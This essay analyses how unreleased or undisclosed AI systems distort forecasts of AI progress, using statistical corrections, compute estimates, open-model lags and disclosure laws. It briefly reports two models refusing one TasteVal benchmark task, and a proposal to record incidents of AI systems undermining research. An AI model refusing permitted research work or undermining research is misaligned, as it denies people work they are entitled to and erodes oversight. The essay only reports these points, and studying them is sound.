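Epidemiologists face a similar problem during an outbreak. Doctors and laboratories report cases late, so the count for the past few days is always too low, and an epidemic that is still growing can seem to have peaked. The usual remedy is to learn from older cases how long reports take. If F(a) is the share of cases that reach the authorities within a time a, and they know of n cases that began that long ago, the estimated total is

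N = n / F(a).

The same formula works for AI milestones that companies reach privately and announce later. If companies disclose half of their milestones within three months, and the public knows of four that were reached three months ago, companies probably reached about eight then. An invented record of milestones from four months shows how the correction changes a trend.

| Months since the milestone | Known so far | Share disclosed by that age | Estimated total |
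|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 100% | 9 |
| 6 | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 5 |

The number of known milestones falls from nine to one, but the corrected number falls only from nine to five. Even that smaller fall may not be real, because the estimate in the last row would have been 10 if companies had announced one more of the newest milestones.

The estimate of eight is almost as uncertain. When each milestone has an even chance of being public after three months, four known ones could easily come from a total of six or 12. If every total seemed equally likely beforehand, a 90% interval would run from 5 to 15. Health authorities usually have thousands of cases, so chance affects their estimates much less.

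The method assumes that companies disclose new milestones as quickly as they disclosed old ones. If they have become more secretive and now disclose only a quarter within three months, four known milestones imply 16 instead of eight. Estimating F only from recent cases would also make the total too low, because the only recent milestones outsiders know about are those with short delays, which makes disclosure look faster than it is. The method estimates only how many milestones the public will eventually hear about, because it leaves out those that companies never reveal.

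Knowing how many milestones are hidden also doesn't show how impressive they are. If secrecy has nothing to do with capability, each of the eight milestones is equally likely to be the best, so the best one has a 50% chance of still being hidden. That chance is smaller if companies announce their greatest successes first, and larger if they hide what is most valuable to competitors.

### Modelling who discloses

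In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a method for samples in which the chance of seeing a value depends on the value itself. His standard example was wages, which economists see only for people who work. People who could earn little are less likely to take a job, so the average wage in the data is higher than the average the whole population could earn.

The method uses one equation for the value of interest and another for whether it becomes visible. In a simple version for AI systems, the average capability of the disclosed systems is

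average = μ + ρσλ(p),

where μ is the average of all systems, σ their spread, and ρ the correlation between capability and the developer's tendency to disclose. The function λ(p) depends on the share p that developers disclose. It is zero when they disclose everything and grows as they disclose less. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, λ is about 0.35 when p is 80% and 0.97 when p is 40%.

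To find μ, an analyst needs something that affects disclosure but not capability. Take two groups of companies that build equally good systems, only one of which has to follow a strict disclosure rule. The companies under the rule disclose 80% of their systems, with an average score of 152 on some index. The others disclose 40%, with an average of 149. The two equations are

152 = μ + 0.35k and 149 = μ + 0.97k,

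where k stands for ρσ. Subtracting one from the other gives k ≈ −4.9, and then μ ≈ 153.7. The average falls as companies disclose less, which suggests that they hide their better systems, and the true average is higher than either published one.

This works only if the two groups are equally good. If the companies without the rule built systems that were three points weaker, there would be no selection to correct, and the method would mistake the difference in quality for selection. For AI, a factor that affects disclosure but not capability is hard to find. The EU AI Act makes developers disclose more, but its stricter duties begin at a threshold of training compute, and compute affects capability. A company's culture of openness has a similar problem, since open companies may differ from secretive ones in talent or money. Without a suitable factor, the calculation still produces an answer,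 but the answer comes from the assumed shape of the distribution, not from evidence about disclosure.

Heckman's method also requires a list of the systems whose values are missing, because the analyst has to know what share the developers disclosed. It could therefore help with a publicly known closed model whose training compute is secret, but not with a system whose existence is secret.

For missing compute figures, the formula at least shows how falling disclosure can distort a trend. If the spread of compute is half a power of ten and the correlation between compute and disclosure is −0.5, typical published compute is too low by a factor of 1.6 when developers disclose half of the figures, and by a factor of 2 when they disclose only 30%. The published trend would therefore understate growth while disclosure was falling, even though developers' preference for hiding the larger figures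 had not changed.

### Worst-case bounds

Charles Manski, another economist, showed how much one can conclude without assuming anything about why values are missing. His method is to fill the gaps first with the lowest possible values and then with the highest.

Costa's audit found training compute for eight of 27 closed systems. If four of those eight were above some threshold, an analyst who ignored the gaps would estimate that half of all closed systems were above it. But none of the other 19 might be, or all of them. The true share must lie between

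4/27 ≈ 15% and (4 + 19)/27 ≈ 85%.

Narrowing this range requires an added assumption, but even a fairly weak one can help a lot. If we assume that hidden systems are at least as likely as known ones to be above the threshold, the lower limit rises from 15% to 50%. Readers who reject that assumption can still use the wider range.

Changes over time are harder to estimate than levels. In a hypothetical earlier year with 25 closed systems, 20 had known compute, and five of those were above the threshold. The share above the threshold that year was between 20% and 40%. If the later share was between 15% and 85%, it could have fallen by as much as 25 percentage points or risen by as much as 65, so the record wouldn't show whether the share went up.

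The bounds also work only for quantities with natural limits, such as a share, which can't be below 0% or above 100%. The average training compute of the 27 systems has no such upper limit, because one enormous training run could raise it by any amount. To bound it, an analyst would need a physical or financial limit on the size of a run. Like Heckman's method, the bounds cover only systems on the list. Three more closed systems that nobody had heard of would widen the range slightly, from 15–85% to 13–87%, but nobody knows whether there are three such systems or 30.

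### How different the hidden systems would have to be

A sensitivity analysis shows what would have to be true for a conclusion to be wrong. Suppose an analyst concludes from the eight known systems that fewer than two thirds of the 27 closed systems are above the threshold. For this to be wrong, at least 18 of the 27 must be above it. Four of the known systems are, so at least 14 of the 19 hidden ones would have to be as well. That is 74%, compared with 50% of the known systems.

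The analyst can then discuss whether a difference of that size is plausible. Here it seems quite possible, since developers appear to be most secretive about their largest models. A conclusion that at least one in ten closed systems was above the threshold would hold whatever the hidden values were, because the four systems known to be above it already make up 15%.

This approach needs no estimate of how secretive companies are, but it also doesn't give the probability that the conclusion is wrong, so two readers can agree on the figure of 74% and still disagree about whether to believe the conclusion. The analysis can also make a conclusion look safer than it is if it tests the wrong kind of difference. A trend may hold if hidden systems are somewhat larger than the known ones, but not if companies change how long they keep systems hidden.

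### Why funnel plots transfer poorly

Medical researchers have several ways to deal with unfavourable results missing from a body of studies. The best known is the funnel plot, which compares small studies with large ones by plotting each result against its precision. The plot should be symmetrical, but becomes lopsided if disappointing small studies are missing. A related method, trim and fill, estimates how many studies are missing, adds mirror images of the most extreme published ones and recalculates the average.

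These methods assume that many studies have measured roughly the same thing. Benchmark records don't meet that assumption, because each comes from a different model and researchers expect the true value to rise. They are trying to measure that rise, but it interferes with a funnel plot.

The scores also lack the differences in precision that a test for a lopsided funnel needs. Medical trials can have 50 patients or 50,000, but every model that takes a 500-question benchmark answers the same 500 questions. The remaining differences in precision come mostly from the score itself. A model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and one that scores 95% has a standard error of about 1 point. High scores therefore look more precise than middling ones even if nobody has hidden anything, so the test could wrongly indicate selective reporting.

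Trim and fill also corrects for the wrong missing results. If the best published score is 90% and the method adds several scores around 60%, the average falls but the record stays at 90%. An unreleased model that scored 95% would change the record, but the method is designed to add missing disappointing results, not missing high scores.

Luck inflates published scores, as when a company publishes only the best of 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. Correcting for this requires the number of variants and the size of the measurement error, and a plot of published scores shows neither. Medical researchers can also look for a surplus of results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, but AI companies have no common threshold for publishing a score. They may publish when a model beats a competitor's, and the competitor's score changes every few months.

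The medical methods are better suited to sets of experiments that measure the same effect, such as how much an AI assistant speeds up programmers. A funnel plot could be useful with 40 such studies of different sizes, but researchers would still have to allow for the assistants improving between the first study and the last.

### TasteVal's list of biases

When the data can't support a numerical correction, researchers can still say which way each bias probably goes. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) do this unusually clearly in *TasteVal*, a benchmark that measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results, a skill they call experimental research taste. The model proposes experiments for eight machine-learning problems, and a second AI agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code.

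The main result is a compute multiplier. If a human expert needs 20 hours on a chip to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it did better than the experts. Among frontier models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

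Jaffe and Sherburn list eight possible biases and separate those that affect the level of the multiplier from those that affect its growth.

| Possible source of bias | Mainly affects | Result may be |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks are small and easy to score, unlike much frontier research | level | too high |
| Tasks lack complications such as coordinating with others | level | too high |
| Researchers made little effort to get the best out of the models | level | too low |
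| Models cost far less per attempt than the experts | level | too low |
| Benchmark doesn't test the choice of research problems | growth | too high |
| Progress so far came without truly new ideas | growth | too high |
| Models run one experiment at a time, not many in parallel | growth | too low |
| Companies may not yet train models for this skill | growth | too low |

Four of the biases go in each direction, but they don't necessarily cancel, because the list doesn't give their sizes. Some could be very large. For example, an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so the model might do much better with an equal budget.

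Jaffe and Sherburn tested one of the biases by hiding the scoring method from two models in four tasks, because real research problems rarely come with a clear score. The models' multipliers fell to 49% and 40% of their normal values. Since the two drops were similar, the experiment gave no sign that the growth rate would differ on less tidy problems. This supports treating the problem as a bias in the level, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant.

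Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the effect of a small amount of missing data. Opus 5.5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, refused to do one of the eight tasks. Counting the refusals as failures would have treated unwillingness as inability, so Jaffe and Sherburn left the task out for those two models. When they scored every model on only the other seven tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 fell slightly, from 2.30 to 2.25.

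None of the eight entries concerns unreleased models, although Jaffe and Sherburn date each model by its general release. A ninth entry would be that the measured level is below the true frontier at any date, and that the growth rate could be too high or too low if the lag before release has changed. With a doubling time of 3 months, a three-month lag would mean that the best internal model had twice the multiplier of the best public one. At the earlier growth rate, the same lag would have meant a gap of only 16%.

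A sensitivity analysis shows whether a changing release lag could have produced the acceleration. If the true doubling time had stayed at 14 months, the lag would have had to shrink by 3.7 months every month to make the doubling time look like 3 months. Over the nine months or so between the change in trend and the release of Opus 5.5, it would have had to shrink by almost three years. It is unlikely that any company in 2025 had unreleased models that far ahead of its public ones.

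The conclusion is weaker at the extremes of the 95% intervals, which allow a doubling time as short as 6.6 months before the change and as long as 5 months after it. In that case, a lag that shrank by about three months in total would be enough to explain the apparent acceleration. The choice of measure is probably a bigger worry than hidden systems. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final results and ignored how much compute the models had used, they found a doubling every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

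### Which corrections forecasters use

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast corrects for hidden systems using the simplest method, an assumed lag. The 2026 update estimates the uplift from public and internal models separately, whereas the AI Futures Project had previously used one number for both. These estimates still rest on expert judgement rather than a statistical model of disclosure.

Reporting-delay models, Heckman's method and Manski's bounds are standard in other fields, but neither of these forecasts applies them, nor do Costa's audit and TasteVal. For now, these methods are best regarded as available in principle. Epoch AI came close to a worst-case bound when it listed 33 models above a compute threshold and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Costa argues that anyone who forecasts from training compute should also publish a model of why values are missing and test the forecast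 against later results under rules fixed in advance.

Bounds and sensitivity analysis are much closer to practical use than reporting-delay models or Heckman's method, because anyone with a list of models can apply them in an afternoon. A reporting-delay model needs a few dozen milestones with both an internal date and a public one, and companies rarely reveal the internal date. Heckman's method needs a factor that affects only disclosure, and there may be no such factor.

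### Can hidden systems explain past forecast errors?

A forecast's error depends on whether it is scored against the date a model finished training or the date it was released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. A forecast of a system of that quality for December 2022 would have been three months too early by the release date and four months too late by the date training finished. The second error can be calculated only because OpenAI later published that date.

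Hidden systems can also cause errors in forecasts about public events. Someone who extended the public trend in January 2023, not knowing that OpenAI had a much better model ready, would probably have underestimated what the public would see by the spring. This kind of error lasts only until the company releases the model, so a lag of seven months can't explain why a forecast was wrong by five years.

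In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario. Sixteen months after publication, this puts reality roughly two to five months behind the scenario. If the forecasters had compared the scenario's internal models with real public ones, a release lag of a few months could account for the whole shortfall. They reduce this risk by estimating public and internal uplift separately, but they can't measure internal uplift directly.

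Another of the project's explanations was that it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. This made later progress on that measure look slower relative to the scenario. Modelling errors were also larger than any likely lag, and much larger than the assumed gap of 1.2 months. A programming mistake in one of the 2025 models changed its median date by about nine months. In the other, Lifland's revisions a month after publication moved his median by 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029.

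One can attribute a forecasting error to hidden systems only in particular cases, after a company has revealed when it first had the system. Until then, when a system doesn't appear by the forecast date, it may not exist, or somebody may have built it and kept it secret. If a company developed a superhuman coder in 2027 and never told anyone, a forecaster who had named that year would be judged wrong.

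## What can outsiders learn from spending, rivals' models and inspections?

A company can keep a model secret, but the chips, electricity and money used to build it are harder to hide. Outsiders can also compare the company's products with those of its rivals, and a few evaluators and governments can ask to inspect the company.

### Estimating a company's total compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. Capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed as a given mix of chips. The figures cover research, training and inference (running finished models, mostly for customers).

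| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The ranges come from simulations. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, staff draw many estimates from a model of each developer, then report the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The ranges reflect only the uncertainties that Epoch AI built into those models, so a wrong assumption could put the true figure outside the range.

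OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total electrical power over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI has to assume which chips OpenAI was using. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, so it estimates that each H100-equivalent needed nearly 2 kilowatts in 2023 but about 1.1 in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years. Rounding alone could put the growth anywhere from 14-fold to 23-fold, if the "0.2" for 2023 stands for anything between 0.15 and 0.25.

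OpenAI's cloud spending provides a second check. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. OpenAI started that year with about 386,000 H100-equivalents and ended it with 1.7 million. If it averaged one million, it paid about $1.80 per chip-hour, which is a plausible price.

The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. In an internal memo, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, almost three quarters of its own, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was reportedly only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year. The capacity figure is also a competitor's estimate.

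SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2. But ownership doesn't reliably show who is using the chips. In 2026 the company agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so assigning the chips there to their owner would now credit the wrong developer.

The ranges for Google and Meta are the widest because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips. Google owned around five million H100-equivalents, but about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini for business customers. Google used some of the other half for recommendation systems. Epoch AI has to guess how much of each half to count as DeepMind's.

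Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but new chips can take months to go into service. About 16 million were running if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, so users outside the table had millions more. Global sales figures therefore can't rule out a large training run by a company outside the table.

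Spending figures are more recent but harder to convert into computing power. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, so four times the money buys only about three times as many hours on the same chips. The financial data also varies in quality. Epoch AI had to base its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending on press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections.

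### Why the total doesn't reveal a hidden model

Most R&D compute doesn't go into the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on R&D compute with the probable cost of the final training runs behind their released models. For OpenAI, it uses an earlier estimate for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

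| Company | Compute spending on R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The companies spent the rest, the larger part of the budget, on experiments, synthetic training data and models they never released. Outsiders can't distinguish spending on an unreleased model from spending on ordinary experiments.

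The shares are rough because MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed only their total spending. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute, chip utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Their estimate for one MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this is too low because total spending still includes the experiments used to develop those models.

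These are also shares of spending, not of computing operations. Chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run. If OpenAI's final runs used 30% of the chips' peak speed and its other research used 15%, the tenth of the money spent on final runs would have paid for about 18% of the operations.

A rough calculation shows how little the total reveals. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers. Half of its capacity at the end of the year was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In 90 days (7.8 million seconds), at 30% of peak speed, they could perform

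870,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 0.3 ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This is the most a single run could have used in that time. A run on a tenth of the research chips would have used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a run on a hundredth of them would have used 2 × 10²⁵, about the estimated compute of GPT-4. OpenAI's total is consistent with a hidden model of any of these sizes, or with no hidden model.

Growth in total research compute is also a poor guide to growth in the largest run. If a company's research compute quadruples in a year while the share used for its largest run falls from 10% to 2.5%, that run uses no more compute than the year before. Totals are more useful for setting an upper limit on a run's size. By the same calculation, a company with only 5,000 H100s couldn't have trained a model with GPT-4's compute in 90 days.

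### What job advertisements add

Job advertisements can reveal a company's plans before it has a product. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) covers openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. OpenAI was advertising 21 jobs related to designing its own chips and 15 for a consumer device that appeared to be portable and have a camera. DeepMind had nine openings in robotics. Anthropic was recruiting people to build realistic settings for training AI agents on long tasks. In a separate study of Chinese companies, Epoch AI found that DeepSeek was advertising a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, a clue to where it planned to get its compute.

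Job advertisements are a much poorer guide to how capable a company's models are. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. When a company expands its sales force, research becomes a smaller share of its job openings even if it hires as many researchers as before. So although research made up only 7% of OpenAI's openings and 12% of Anthropic's, this doesn't show that research had become less important.

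Companies also don't advertise every job. xAI listed 27 openings for people to produce or label training data, while the other three listed none, although AI companies generally rely on such work. The others tend to outsource it or hire less visibly. Mark Zuckerberg personally courted top researchers for Meta's new AI laboratory. Counts of job advertisements may therefore miss some of the hires that matter most for progress.

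Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that Anthropic advertised for experts in severe harms. A spokesperson said that the job titles name the exact harm because the company needs to do so to recruit suitable candidates. Outsiders can learn from the titles which dangers Anthropic wants to test for, but not whether any of its models pose them. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of job openings at Anthropic and OpenAI, so forecasters can at least date changes in what the companies are looking for.

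### Rivals' models as a check on secrecy

If competitors soon match a model without help from its developer, the developer's secret methods can't have given it a long lead. Open-weight models suit this comparison because anyone can test them.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the frontier between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and looked for the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted the open model as level with an earlier leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

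This rule favors open models, because a model with few or inconsistent scores can win 5% of the resamples even if it is probably worse. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag would have been six months. The average gap of 8 index points supports the longer figure, since the frontier takes between six and seven months to gain 8 points at its recent pace of 14 or 15 a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results for particular skills, and these lags are also longer than four months, at 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

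A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks put open models' lag behind closed ones at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions aren't publicly available, and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The analysts divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each step.

The difference suggests that developers of open models train more heavily for public tests or don't remove all the test questions from their training data. Either would make public benchmarks understate the lag. But private benchmarks may overstate it. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through hosting companies that promise not to store data, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach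 a step early by luck.

Even for the same two companies, the lag can double depending on the measure. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same steps 4.3 months later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) instead averaged several benchmarks in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. By that average, open models caught up after 8.5 months, when DeepSeek released an improved R1.

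Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models have taken about half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. But they have only three eras to compare, and the latest figure depends on the starting point. Open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found instead that the lag has grown since R1 came out. Given this evidence, it is too early to say that secrets are spreading faster.

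A more serious problem is that a rival can copy what a model does without discovering how its developer built it. One way is distillation, which means training on the other model's answers. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges. They also report that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but this is weak evidence of copying, since the model could have picked up the name from AI-generated text on the web.

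The open-weight lag underestimates the lead a company could get from a model it never releases. Suppose a company has a secret training method that its rivals would need 18 months to rediscover, but they can copy the finished model's behaviour in four months. If the company releases the model, an outsider who sees rivals catch up four months later might conclude that the secret gave the company only a four-month lead. If the company keeps the model to itself, its rivals have nothing to copy and its lead could last 18 months.

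A rival's lag can also make secret methods look more important than they are, because the rival may know the methods but lack the chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2. A Chinese developer with limited compute could stay months behind even if American companies published all their methods.

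Neither lag estimate includes closed models without published scores. For example, Epoch AI's data include an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, but it has no index score and can't affect the result. To compare open models with the best existing systems, an analyst would have to add the time that companies hold finished closed models before releasing them. Cloutier and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released the related model Fable. With that delay, open models that were four months behind the public frontier would be nearly eight months behind the private one. The real gap would be somewhat smaller, because open models also exist for some time before their release.

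### What silence can show

The best-known inference from missing papers comes from the Second World War. Physicists published about a hundred papers on nuclear fission in 1939, the year after its discovery, but American physicists began to withhold their work on it in 1940. That year Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, and a colleague reported that uranium atoms can split spontaneously. By his own account, Flyorov was serving in the air force early in 1942 when he looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh to see how others had responded. He found no response and almost nothing about fission. The leading researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

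The story is essentially true, but the letter's importance is easy to exaggerate. Soviet spies had been reporting on British work towards a bomb since the autumn of 1941, so the Soviet government had better evidence than missing papers. It is unclear how much Flyorov influenced Stalin's decision later in 1942 to resume research on uranium.

In this case, a busy field of research had gone quiet within about a year, which was so unusual that the silence was strong evidence. AI companies, by contrast, often publish nothing about a subject for ordinary reasons.

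Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has made a certain breakthrough. If it has, there is a 90% chance that it will publish nothing on the subject this year. If it hasn't, there is still a 60% chance of silence, perhaps because its researchers are busy with something else. After a year of silence, the probability of a breakthrough is

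(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

The increase is small because silence is only one and a half times as likely with the breakthrough as without it. If the chance of silence without the breakthrough were 5%, which may be closer to Flyorov's situation, silence would raise the probability of the breakthrough to 82%.

In the first example, an ordinary paper would be more informative than silence. A company with the breakthrough has a 10% chance of publishing anything on the subject, compared with 40% for a company without it, so if a paper appears, the probability that the company has the breakthrough falls from 20% to 6%.

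Silence becomes weaker evidence of a breakthrough as companies become more secretive about all their research. If a company makes it harder to publish anything, the chance of silence might rise to 98% with a breakthrough and 95% without one. Silence would then raise the probability of a breakthrough by only half a percentage point.

An analyst can also easily count the same silence several times, because a company that published nothing in the spring for ordinary reasons will probably publish nothing in the summer for the same reasons. Treating four silent quarters as independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability too far, from 20% to 56%.

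A more specific change would be better evidence. If one team stops publishing on a method while its colleagues keep publishing on other subjects, a general publication policy can't explain the difference. Even then, the project may have failed or the researchers may have moved to another company.

Outsiders can learn more from a company's public actions than from its silence. Cloutier and colleagues recall two clues that OpenAI was working on reasoning models before it released o1: a paper on rewarding the individual steps of an answer, and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. These clues are easier to recognise in hindsight, since OpenAI published many other papers and hired many other people.

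### What evaluators and governments can see

Outside evaluators can test some models before the public can use them. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model, and estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. Other forecasters could use the result once METR added it to its public chart on 8 May, but only as a lower limit, because METR's tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

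Such tests don't remove selection, because the developer decides which models to submit and on what terms. For example, METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI had required the right to review and approve the text. If evaluators have signed confidentiality agreements, forecasters can't take their silence to mean that they have seen nothing new.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, also covers models that companies use only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they have given the office. The office may share these with other parts of government, but the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so forecasters can't use them. Even officials may not learn how capable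 a model is, because the summaries concern risk and needn't include benchmark scores or training compute.

The public gets less detailed information under SB 53. Developers must publish their procedures for managing risks, including risks from internal use. From 2027 the office must also publish anonymised, combined information about serious safety incidents. A forecaster could use this to follow incidents across the industry, but not to tell which company had the most advanced model.

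Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to hand over documentation that includes training compute, and can demand access to a model to evaluate it. It has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026. Officials must protect trade secrets, so forecasters don't normally see what companies send.

Forecasters may still be able to use the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission has to publish. The Act's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP, so a listing gives a rough lower limit on a model's training compute, which the developer may have kept secret. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies offer on the European market, so a company that used a model only for its own research could probably keep it off the list.

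Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose data that would show more directly how companies use AI in their own research. Their metrics include how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its compute among uses, and how much of its research budget goes to capital, such as computing, rather than staff. They also suggest recording incidents in which AI systems undermine the research process.

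Knowing how a company divides its compute would probably help most with hidden systems. Suppose a company reported that running AI research assistants used 30% of its research compute, up from 5% a year earlier. Forecasters would learn that internal use had increased greatly, even if they didn't know which model the company was using.

Whether forecasters would see such a figure depends on who collects it. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track these metrics themselves and that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. Forecasters could follow the general trend from published totals, but a sudden change at one company would be hard to see. If one of five equally large companies increased its share from 10% to 50% and the others stayed at 10%, the industry average would rise only to 18%. Chan and colleagues also want independent organisations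 to use public sources to estimate the division of compute and the number of researchers. Forecasters could use those estimates freely, but the estimates would have the same uncertainties as Epoch AI's figures on chips.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long. Spending is also an imperfect measure of how much research the agents do, because it rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model for the same work.
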